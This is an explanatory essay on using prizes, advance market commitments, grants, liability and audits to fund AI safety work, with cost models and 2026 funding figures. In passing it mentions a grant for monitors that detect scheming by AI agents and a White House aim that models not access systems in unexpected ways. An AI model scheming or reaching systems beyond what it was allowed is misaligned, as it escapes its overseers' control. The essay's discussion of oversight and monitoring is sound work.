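# Can advance market commitments and prizes steer AI developers toward safety-relevant work?

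## How prizes and purchase commitments work

A funder that wants artificial intelligence (AI) companies to do more safety work can pay researchers up front, through grants and salaries, and hope that they find something useful, or it can announce what it wants and pay whoever delivers it. Economists call the first approach push funding and the second pull funding. Prizes, such as the one the British government offered in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea, are the oldest kind of pull funding. A newer kind is the advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, a future product that meets a specification.

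Safety work here means research or products that make AI systems easier to understand, test, verify or keep to their intended purpose. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs, and compute verification, technical methods for proving to outsiders what AI hardware is doing. No funder has yet made a large commitment of this kind for safety work, so most of the evidence comes from medicines, climate technology and older prize contests.

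The choice between push and pull funding depends a good deal on what funders and researchers each know. *On How to Improve World Health* (Kremer 2004) points out that grant-makers cannot watch everything researchers do with the money, and that they rely on applicants for much of what they know about a project's chances. In the 1980s the US Agency for International Development spent $60 million on a malaria vaccine that it had expected within five years. The agency later discovered that some of the money had been diverted and that the project director had taken kickbacks. One bad project proves little about grants in general, and Kremer calls push programmes essential.

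Pull funding leaves the judgment about whether a project will succeed to the teams that would do the work, who have the best information. A team that must spend its own money before it can win has a reason to stay out unless it expects to succeed. *Market Shaping*, Renaissance Philanthropy's guide for donors, credits this point to Kremer. However, the funder must describe the result before anyone has produced it, which nobody can do for much of science. Williams reports in *Innovation inducement prizes* that there is wide agreement that prizes rarely suit basic research for this reason.

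### Four ways to pay for a result

An inducement prize is a fixed award, announced beforehand, for whoever first or best meets stated criteria. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) contrasts such prizes with recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which reward past achievement. The entrants bear the whole risk of failure. The sponsor doesn't need to know who will win or how, but it must set the right conditions for winning. That was easy for the Wolfskehl prize, which went to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but harder for the $1 million prize that the Rockefeller Foundation offered in 1994 for a quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 per cent accurate, cost under 25 cents and work when used by health workers with two hours' training, and nobody ever claimed the prize.

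The prize rules determine who owns a winning invention. Williams describes how some corporate sponsors insist on controlling the rights, others take a licence, and others leave all the rights with the inventor. Ownership would matter more to a safety funder than to most sponsors, because a method that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's users.

A retroactive prize rewards work that already exists, with the aim of leading other researchers to expect similar awards later. The funder does not have to specify the work in advance, but does need a jury whose judgement people trust. Researchers bear the risk that their work will fail and the risk that a future jury will not value it. One scheme from the discussion around Delaney's *AI safety prizes* would spend $1 billion on awards for ten years of work. Ten successive annual juries would consider each of those years, and each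 jury would give $10 million to whoever had most "made things go well" in the year under review. The winners of a retroactive prize normally keep what they made, unless the funder buys it. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on daguerreotype photography and put the technique in the public domain, and others soon improved it.

With milestone payments, a funder divides a large goal into steps and pays a set sum as each is completed. NASA, the US space agency, paid SpaceX roughly $400 million this way towards the Falcon 9 rocket. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, a traditional contract that reimbursed the supplier's expenses would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion. The funder and the firm share the risk. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A 2006 NASA program shows how government can move at the speed* notes that the companies paid part of their own development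 costs, while NASA stood to lose whatever it had paid for early steps if the last one was never completed. The funder also has to know more than a prize sponsor, because it must choose its contractors at the outset and understand the route well enough to price each stage. SpaceX could also sell the finished rocket to other customers.

The AMC comes from vaccine policy. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for diseases such as malaria that mainly affect poor countries (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). In an example from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, a low-income country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $14 for the first 200 million treatments, which makes a market of about $3 billion. The firm is paid only if it develops the vaccine and a country wants it enough to pay the $1. The firm keeps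 its patent, but in return it accepts a cap on the long-run price or licenses other manufacturers. The sponsor therefore has to set a price and a quantity in advance, as well as a specification.

Requiring buyers to pay something tests whether they want the product. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have typically produced demonstrations, not products for wide use, and they recommend making payment depend on a market test. In 1992, a group of American electric utilities used such a test when it offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator, with most of the money depending on the sale of 250,000 units by 1997. Whirlpool won on the technical specification a year later, but sales fell short, which many observers blame on the price, and the company never collected. The prize failed to change which refrigerators people had at home, but the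 sales condition kept the utilities from paying for one that few people wanted.

Nan Ransohoff, who helped launch Frontier, an AMC for carbon removal, offers a rule of thumb in *How to start an advance market commitment* (Works in Progress, 2024). If a product only needs to be invented, and ordinary demand will support it from there, a prize is simpler. If the product will still lack customers once it exists, an AMC fits better. If the funder already knows who should build it, it can contract with that firm directly. By this rule, an interpretability method that anyone can copy from a paper suits a prize, and a verification device that has to be manufactured by the thousand suits an AMC.

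### What a firm needs before it competes

A firm has reason to compete if its chance of winning, multiplied by the payment, exceeds its cost:

*p* × *V* > *C*

A start-up that would have to spend $20 million and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of success needs a payment above $200 million, because the payment has to cover the failures as well as the success. Nine times in ten the funder pays nothing, so its average outlay is about the $20 million that a grant would have cost.

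The same calculation applies to much larger sums. *Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) simulates a scheme that would pay each successful vaccine maker $37.7 billion on average. A firm with a 30 per cent chance of success would value that award at $11.3 billion when deciding whether to invest. The costliest of ten firms would expect to spend $9.0 billion, so a much smaller award would have left some candidates out.

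The payment has to be larger when several teams compete for it. Suppose ten start-ups like the one above enter, with independent chances of success, and only the first to finish gets paid. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, but each team has only a 6.5 per cent chance of being paid, so the payment each one needs rises to about $307 million. The teams will duplicate some of each other's work, but they may also try different routes, and the funder is far more likely to get a result than with a single team.

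Delay also raises the required payout. If the money arrives five years after the spending, and the entrant's investors want 15 per cent a year, a required payout of $200 million becomes about $402 million. The funder can invest its billion in the meantime, and Delaney argues that high returns could make paying later more than twice as good as paying now. But as a reply to that essay points out, waiting helps only if the funder expects better returns than the entrant does.

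Firms may also doubt that the funder will pay. A firm that puts the chance of being paid at 80 per cent needs $250 million where it would otherwise need $200 million. More rivals at least bring more attempts, but an honest funder gets nothing for this extra $50 million. Firms have some reason for doubt. According to the essay *Pulling on AI safety with money*, the prize organisation XPRIZE once imposed new rules in the middle of a contest, and many competitors dropped out. With ten rivals, five years and 80 per cent confidence, the required payment comes to about $770 million, which is more than three-quarters of the billion for a single target.

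All this assumes that the firm has $20 million to lose, which many researchers do not. A funder can add some grants, or investors can back an entrant in return for a share of the winnings. *Market Shaping Resources*, from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago programme on pull funding, treats the innovation's value to society as the most a funder should offer.

### The hold-up problem

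A firm has most reason to doubt that it will recover its development costs when there is only one buyer. Imagine a vaccine that costs $500 million to develop and then $1 a dose to make, and a single government agency that wants 100 million doses. The firm needs at least $6 a dose to break even, but once it has spent the $500 million, any price above $1 is better than no sales. The agency has a budget to protect, so it offers $2. The firm accepts and loses $400 million. A firm that expects this won't develop the vaccine, and the agency goes without one it might gladly have bought at $6 a dose.

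Economists call this the hold-up problem. One senior drug company executive said, "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS," explaining that the company would have to give it away (Center for Global Development, 2005).

To keep itself from bargaining down the price of a finished product, a sponsor can fix the price before the firm spends anything, in a form that a court will enforce. Kremer notes that courts have treated such public promises as binding contracts, and have upheld the rulings of independent adjudicators whom the sponsor named in advance. Setting money aside without fixing a price is not enough. Project Bioshield, a US programme for defences against bioterrorism, had authority to spend nearly $6 billion but committed to no particular price, so the government could still bargain after a product was developed. The authority also lapsed after five years, probably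 before most new products could be ready. Companies told the Center for Global Development's working group that the legislation had not gone far enough.

Even a firm price may not lead a supplier to build enough capacity. Kremer and colleagues show that if the sponsor simply adds a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier can build a small factory and still collect the entire fund, only more slowly. They propose tying the subsidy to a capacity commitment.

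How much hold-up affects AI developers depends on the product. A device for checking what chips are doing might have only two or three governments as customers, which would put its maker in the same position as the vaccine firm. The inventor of an interpretability method has a different problem, since nobody needs to buy the method once it is published.

### Why safety work may be undersupplied, and what a payment adds

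Ideas are easy to share and hard to restrict, so whoever pays to develop one tends to collect only part of its value. A company that finds a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in its models bears the full cost of the research, but the benefit also goes to rivals who copy the method and to members of the public who aren't its customers. If the company weighs only its own part of the gain, it will do less of this research than society as a whole would want.

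That is a reason to suspect undersupply, but it doesn't show how large the undersupply is. Customers also want AI systems that follow instructions, so the market already pays for some safety work. A prize for such work may reward a company for something it would have done anyway. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the payment. If there was an even chance that somebody would have produced a $200 million result without the prize, the funder pays $400 million, on average, for each additional result.

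Prizes are hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Williams treats this as the basic difficulty and finds very little evidence that overcomes it. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the first AMC, for pneumococcal vaccine, concede that they cannot say whether or when the vaccines would have arrived without it.

### Three meanings of "steer"

Whether a payment adds anything also depends on whose behavior it has to change. "Steering" AI developers can mean at least three things, and evidence that payments can do one of them is often poor evidence that they can do another.

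It can mean drawing in new firms, as with the start-up above, and there is some evidence that pull funding does this. When Frontier surveyed its latest group of suppliers at the end of 2023, 71 per cent of the founders said its launch had played a role in their decision to start a carbon removal company. The survey was anonymous, but Frontier had picked these founders and was paying them, so the figure probably overstates Frontier's influence.

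Steering AI developers can mean shifting effort inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Such a company does not lack money, and the cost of a safety project to it is what the same engineers and chips would have earned on something else. If a $20 million safety project ties up people and hardware that would otherwise have brought in $100 million, then *C* in the entry condition is $100 million. At a 10 per cent chance of winning, the payment would have to exceed $1 billion. An offer could therefore draw many start-ups into a field without changing what the largest companies do.

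It can also mean scaling up something that already exists, such as fitting a working verification device to many more chips. Economists call a product that is nearly ready a technologically close target, and one that still needs basic research a distant target. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best contract differs markedly with the product's stage of development. The funder may have little idea whether a distant target can work. When the target is close, the funder can look at test results and the main task is to get enough capacity built, but the firm may know far better than the funder what each unit costs to make.

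## The case for paying for AI safety results

The idea of a very large reward for AI safety predates the fortunes that might now fund one. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours looking into a contest worth up to $1 billion for open problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The researcher was "mildly excited" about the idea, but only if the contest was run especially well. Funders seemed willing, but nobody had a good target. The forum post *What's an AI alignment result or product that would make sense* asked readers for a result that would deserve $1 billion, and predicted that defining it and judging the entries would take a lot of work.

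Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a similar suggestion in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper about whether companies should publish their most capable models. In two sentences, they proposed rewards of "millions or billions of dollars" for safety breakthroughs, for example in interpretability, to make safety progress as lucrative as progress in capability. Manifold's rough notes, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety.

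Three fuller proposals came in 2026. *Pulling on AI safety with money* appeared on the forum LessWrong in May, as an entry in a $20,000 contest that Dwarkesh Patel announced in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. Patel asked entrants what they would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The second proposal was another contest entry, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author argued that grantmaking grows only as fast as funders can hire, and that AI safety needs ways of giving that grow with the money. Delaney published the third proposal on 31 July.

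### More money than grantmakers can place

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. About half is a stake Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund, and the rest is shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth another $112 billion at the listing price.

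Before the listing, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated the yearly spending that such stakes could fund. The estimate counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, and assumed that the donors would want to spend a tenth each year, which gives $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15 per cent, the figure would be around $100 billion. Using Anthropic's listing price and adding the Public Benefit Fund raises the lower figure to about $47 billion.

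Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for spending.

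Even so, the advocates doubt that the existing funders could distribute a large increase in funding. Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014, expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May, its staff wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. They wrote that when they hire one person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* also describes good grants going unmade. One commenter on the recruitment post, drawing on an estimate by the grantmaker Julian Hazell, put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers at about 50.

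A grantmaker has to judge each project before the work is done, so twice as many projects need roughly twice as many grantmakers. A prize sponsor writes the conditions once and judges only what entrants deliver. Raising the award from $10 million to $100 million takes no extra staff, and anyone can enter, including people no funder has heard of.

The severity of the grantmaker shortage depends on how much money each grantmaker can place. Suppose a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate, or $3.7 billion a year, went to AI safety. If each grantmaker could place $30 million a year, the field would need 123 of them. At $100 million each, it would need 37, which is fewer than it already has.

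Several readers of the recruitment post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. One divided a rough figure of 1,400 people working on AI safety by the 50 grantmakers and said that 28 people each, or about three organisations of ordinary size, did not seem an impossible load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the work is creating organisations. Staff identify a gap, search for a founder and help the founder start. Another reader named five safety groups that could each use an extra $10 million and asked why any money was idle. The post's author answered that such groups might want other donors, fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for additional funding, or be waiting in the queue.

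These answers partly support the advocates, because a large prize might relieve a shortage of founders. They offer less support if good judgment is scarce, because a sponsor also needs it to choose the target and write rules that hold up when people try to exploit them. Austin, a commenter on Delaney's post, added that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. Prizes probably save labour per dollar, but mainly when the awards are large and the rules are easy to apply.

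### What researchers know about their own chances

The LessWrong author gives an example of a result a funder might want without knowing whom to pay for it: a cheap security measure that makes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it) less likely by a stated percentage. Independent forecasters would judge the reduction. Delaney argues more generally that applicants know things about their prospects that they can't credibly convey.

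Suppose two teams each ask for $10 million. One privately thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of success and the other 5 per cent, but both write confident applications, so a grantmaker may be unable to tell them apart. If the funder offers a $100 million prize instead, entering makes sense only for a team that puts its chance above 10 per cent, so the first team enters and the second stays out. The funder benefits from what the teams know without having to find it out.

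This works only if teams judge themselves well, and overconfident teams will enter too. It also selects teams that are confident they can meet the written conditions, which is useful only if those conditions describe something valuable. Delaney therefore recommends prizes where the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to check. By that standard, Delaney considers compute verification the best prospect and doubts that anyone can yet write a detailed specification for a solution to alignment.

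### Drawing in founders and investors

Most philanthropic money for AI safety goes to people who already work on it. The LessWrong author wants to reach the founders and investors who have flocked to AI companies, and thinks profit would attract them to safety work too. An investor would pay a team's costs in return for a share of the prize, and would fund the team generously and let it work without interference because that is the way to make money. Safety experts would decide how much each result was worth, and investors would look for people who could deliver it, so the experts would not have to run the projects themselves.

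The hope is that paying for results will attract "general managers", Ransohoff's term in *There should be 'general managers' for more of the world's important problems* for very capable people who feel responsible for solving a whole problem. At present, many people each work on one part. The LessWrong author admits that prize money would attract managers devoted to whatever the sponsor had specified, and that they might leave once they were paid.

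The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes several sizes of payment. The largest is a prize of at least $100 million for reaching one target that is difficult but easy to understand. For products such as interpretability tools or secure computing clusters, donors would top up the price that AI companies pay, as in an advance market commitment for vaccines. Smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 would pay for single results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim. The post relies on the record of earlier contests in spaceflight and driverless cars to support these proposals.

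Delaney adds that some researchers would risk their reputations by accepting donations from the staff of AI companies, especially their leaders. A prize with published criteria and independent judges would reduce that worry, though not remove it.

It is disputed how much the size of a prize matters. The Rethink Priorities researcher guessed that the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems, had drawn 7 million hours of work over about 20 years. The researcher thought a reasonably successful alignment prize might draw a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work. But the researcher doubted that $1 billion would attract many more entries than $100 million, and the smaller prize would cost only about $570 per hour. Austin is also skeptical of large sums, and recalls that a blog's book review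 contest found good writers while some very well-paid essay prizes disappointed.

The hours are guesses based on other guesses, and most of the examples are people who can work with a pen or a laptop. A mathematician may spend evenings on a famous problem for the prestige, but a company that designs and manufactures a verification device has to pay engineers and suppliers. The award for such work has to be large enough to meet the entry condition, so the advocates' case for big sums is stronger for hardware than for ideas.

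### Paying nothing for failure

Delaney's simplest argument is that a funder who pays afterwards pays only for work that turned out to be valuable. This is true, but it saves less money than it seems to. If a start-up's $20 million project has a 10 per cent chance of success, it takes a $200 million award to draw the start-up in. That award costs the funder $20 million on average, as much as a grant.

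A prize saves the funder money when competitors are too optimistic. Suppose a start-up pursues a $200 million prize because it believes it has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the funder's average outlay is $10 million, while a grant would have cost $20 million. The start-up and its investors bear the difference. Cautious competitors want extra compensation for the risk, so the prize has to exceed $200 million and the funder spends more on average than it would on a grant.

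According to Rethink Priorities, a failed prize can also waste time that entrants could have spent on better work and, if the prize is famous, damage a young field's reputation. A funder who keeps the money can at least try again with a different target.

### Letting the money grow

A donor who holds shares in an AI company may expect them to rise steeply. Funding a grant means giving up those shares now, while offering a prize lets the donor keep them until somebody wins. Delaney notes that waiting might also save experts' time, since more capable AI systems could help judge the entries.

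One commenter answered Delaney's claim for waiting with an example. If everyone can double their money in a year, a competitor values £1 million today as much as £2 million in a year's time, and the donor gains nothing by waiting. The argument fits in one line:

*S* = *V* × ((1 + *e*) / (1 + *f*))ᵀ

Here *V* is the prize that would be large enough if paid immediately, *e* is the yearly return entrants demand, *f* is the yearly return the funder earns, *T* is the number of years before payment, and *S* is what the funder must set aside today. If *V* is $200 million and the wait is five years, a funder that earns 30 per cent a year must set aside $108 million when entrants demand 15 per cent. If the funder earns 15 per cent and entrants demand 30, it must set aside $369 million.

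The case therefore depends on whether donors can earn more than the people backing a competitor. In July, when Delaney wrote, that was plausible for Anthropic's staff, because they owned shares that most outsiders could not buy. Anyone has been able to buy those shares since 19 November. The donors' advantage is mostly gone, because an investor who expects the shares to double will want at least as high a return from a risky safety start-up.

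Shares also make poor backing for a promise. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on the third day of trading, so a prize fund that held $200 million of them at the opening would have had $157 million left. Delaney advises running a prize from a vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy, which suggests holding safer assets and accepting lower returns. The founders' pledges are even weaker backing. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Prize competitors could rely on that money only after the founders handed it over or signed a binding commitment.

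There may be little time for growth anyway. According to the recruitment post, many employees of leading AI companies expect full automation of AI research within a year or two. If safety results are needed in one year instead of five, the saving at the favourable rates above falls from 46 per cent to 12 per cent.

### What the advocates concede

Delaney warns that with bad winning conditions, "people will Goodhart you!" This refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once rewards depend on it. Entrants will satisfy the wording of a careless specification but miss its purpose. Even a careful specification may pull researchers away from something more important. Expert judges can look past the wording, but judging takes their time, and entrants learn what impresses them.

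The LessWrong post proposes spending a few million dollars on choosing targets before offering billions for them. Safety researchers would value a long list of outcomes, perhaps by dividing up play money, and lawyers and economists would then work out which outcomes a contract could cover. Rethink Priorities suggests holding back any prize question until nearly all alignment researchers accept it, the intended entrants like it, and a sceptic has tried to find flaws in it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum would reserve 5 to 10 per cent of each large programme's budget for people who show how to game its measure. These precautions are sensible, but they take time from the few experts whom the advocates want to spare.

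Competition also gives teams a reason to hide early results, dead ends and useful tools from each other, so some will repeat work a rival has already done. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found.

For entrants with no money to risk, Delaney would combine push and pull funding, and the Effective Altruism Forum author also wants prizes to complement grantmakers. If a grant covers half of the start-up's $20 million, a $100 million prize is enough for it to enter. The average cost to the funder is still $20 million, and a team still needs a 10 per cent chance of winning for entry to be worthwhile. But the funder now loses $10 million on every team that fails, and someone has to choose which teams get grants, which the advocates hoped to avoid.

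## The case for grants, legal duties and ordinary market pressure

The largest funders of AI safety research still give grants, even though it is hard to choose teams before they have achieved anything, because they think much of the research is at too early a stage for a prize. Other critics of prizes think AI companies should pay for safety work themselves. Some of them want the law to hold companies responsible for the risks they create, and others think customers already insist on safe products.

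### Paying researchers before they have results

A prize needs a test that reliably separates success from failure, and AI safety has few of these. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, which sets out a philanthropic research programme, describes many current tests as brittle and easy to train for. A sponsor who offered $100 million for a model that passed such a test could pay for one that misbehaves as soon as people use it for something else. Designing better tests is part of the research, and nobody can specify the result in advance. Schmidt Sciences therefore funds academics and non-profit researchers directly. It argues that companies often have less reason to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits may be years away.

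This research must also be paid for long before it produces results. In July 2026 Resolution, an alignment non-profit launched in June, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution says that $108 million is a base sum and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The money will pay for salaries well above academic levels, AI systems that help with the reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments.

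If Resolution had to finance the same work by competing for a prize it had a 10 per cent chance of winning, the prize would have to exceed $1.6 billion. Resolution would still need investors who could afford to lose $160 million.

A grant can also pay for negative results. Resolution aims either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard. Proof that a popular approach cannot work might save other teams years, but a prize for a solution would pay nothing for it. Delaney's smaller prizes for promising failures would reward some of these results, though a judge would have to decide which failures were promising.

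Researchers funded upfront also lose less by publishing early. Delaney concedes that prizes discourage this kind of sharing. Resolution plans to spend a small part of its base grant on other groups' research and on shared infrastructure for the field, which it would have little reason to do in a contest with one winner.

Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. That is evidence against the argument that grantmakers cannot award large sums quickly, but the founders were unusually easy to assess. According to Resolution, they include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and others from its alignment team, which had already run a £30 million research fund, the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave that fund $7.5 million, as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. A prize is more useful to a capable team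 that funders don't already know.

The conditions on the $52 million concern staff and computers, so Resolution could receive the full $160 million without discovering anything. Kremer's malaria vaccine example shows how badly funding research without requiring results can turn out. But Resolution hopes to raise larger sums once it can show success, so it has a reason to produce results even though no contract ties the money to them.

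Even if grantmakers cannot see how hard researchers work, prizes are not necessarily better than grants. In *Push or Pull?*, Rietzke and Chen (2016) model a researcher who knows more than the funder about a project's prospects and whose effort is partly hidden. They find that paying for performance may not be the best contract even when the result is the only evidence of that hidden effort. The model doesn't show how often grants do better.

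### How the larger grant programmes work

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than Coefficient Giving, though only part of it will go to AI safety. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said in March that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. This includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to disease research and resilience. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, later reported that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI model safety, defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, and research on young people.

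By December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It had awarded about $41 million in all of 2025. The $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

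The OpenAI Foundation's staff investigate each proposal and recommend grants to its board. *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* is the Foundation's advertisement for a "founding grantmaker", whose duties include working out which organisations ought to exist, finding people to start them, and helping safety researchers obtain and use AI resources. The advertisement somewhat supports the complaint that grantmakers are scarce, since America's richest charity was still looking for someone to build up its model safety grants.

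A prize would be a poor way to fund some of the work the Foundation wants to support. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safer partly through independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. A testing body has to pay its staff every year, so a single award for founding one would not keep it open.

The AI Safety Fund is much smaller. Four AI developers and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund received over 100 proposals in its latest round and awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, or roughly half a million dollars each. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Small grants are not always quick. The fund called for proposals in late 2024 and announced these grants in December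 2025.

In its draft terms (2024), the AI Safety Fund promised that it was independent of its donors and that their critics could still win grants. The fund's outside manager has since closed, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has taken over. Researchers who want to criticise those companies now have to trust the companies' own association to keep that promise.

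All these grants pay people to study AI safety, but none requires a developer to use the findings. The grants also don't rule out prizes. Christopher Snyder, who helped design the pneumococcal AMC, and his colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper that pull funding "is meant to supplement, not replace" direct support for research (quoted in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*).

### Making companies answer for the risk

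Supporters of legal duties focus on the company that creates the danger. A developer might expect to earn $500 million from a new model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage to people who are not its customers. The expected damage is $1 billion, so if the developer must pay for any damage, it would expect to lose $500 million by releasing the model. If somebody then invents a $50 million safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected damage falls to $100 million. The developer can install the safeguard, release the model and expect to earn $350 million.

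A prize for inventing the safeguard gives the developer no reason to delay release until the safeguard exists. Without liability, the developer earns its $500 million whether or not anybody wins the prize, and it may not want to spend $50 million installing the winning invention. A funder could pay for installation too, but then a charity would be covering a cost that, on this view, belongs to the company. The company could also still release other dangerous models for which no safeguard exists.

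Liability works less well for the largest disasters. If the developer is worth $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster costs it only $200 million on average. Releasing the model without the safeguard becomes profitable again. Courts may also struggle to establish whose model caused the damage, and they usually award compensation only after it has happened.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could refuse to cover a model without safeguards or charge more for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want governments to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. However, insurers' funds are also limited, and few insurers could pay out $100 billion.

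### How an audit requirement creates customers

A government can also require companies to show that their safeguards work before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts get access to confidential information, check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with a set standard. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

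If the law required such an audit every year, every developer would have to buy one. The auditors would need tools, such as software that detects changes in a deployed model, methods for examining a model's internals, and ways to inspect secret material without leaking it. Investors could then back the toolmakers in the hope that they would sell to auditors and developers. As with an AMC, suppliers would know their product would have customers, but the AI companies would pay and nobody would have to fix a price in advance.

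The requirement would help most with tools that are nearly ready. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Auditors can't yet reach the third or fourth level, so companies couldn't comply with a law that required the fourth now. Brundage and colleagues call on philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the missing research.

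Whoever writes the audit standard also faces much the same difficulty as a prize sponsor. If the standard is vague, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one, and cheap tools that help companies pass will sell well. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

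The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised its preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the administration met six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on dates with them.

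By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House says the controls are meant partly to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

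The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Six large customers are still valuable to the few firms that can already audit a frontier developer. But a new firm can't build anything in four weeks, so the first contracts will probably go to existing auditors. A start-up that needs three years to develop a better inspection tool must guess whether the companies will still be buying audits by then. It will discount their promise much as a competitor discounts a prize the sponsor might not pay.

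### What customers already pay for

Companies that build AI into their products have reasons to want fewer mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency may pay for extra safety training or pay more for a safer model.

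Tsoy turns this into a game between one upstream provider, which owns the AI model, and at least two downstream firms that compete for customers. Everyone maximises profit, and they move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
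4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents. In slightly simplified notation, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ʳ)ˢ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how expensive accidents are. *k* is the amount of the firm's own safety data, and *n* is the amount of the provider's. The exponent *r* lies between 0 and 1, because general data from the provider is less useful to a travel agency than data about its own bookings. The exponent *s* sets how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. Each firm adds data until the next item would cost more than it saves.

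A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers but the industry as a whole does not, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

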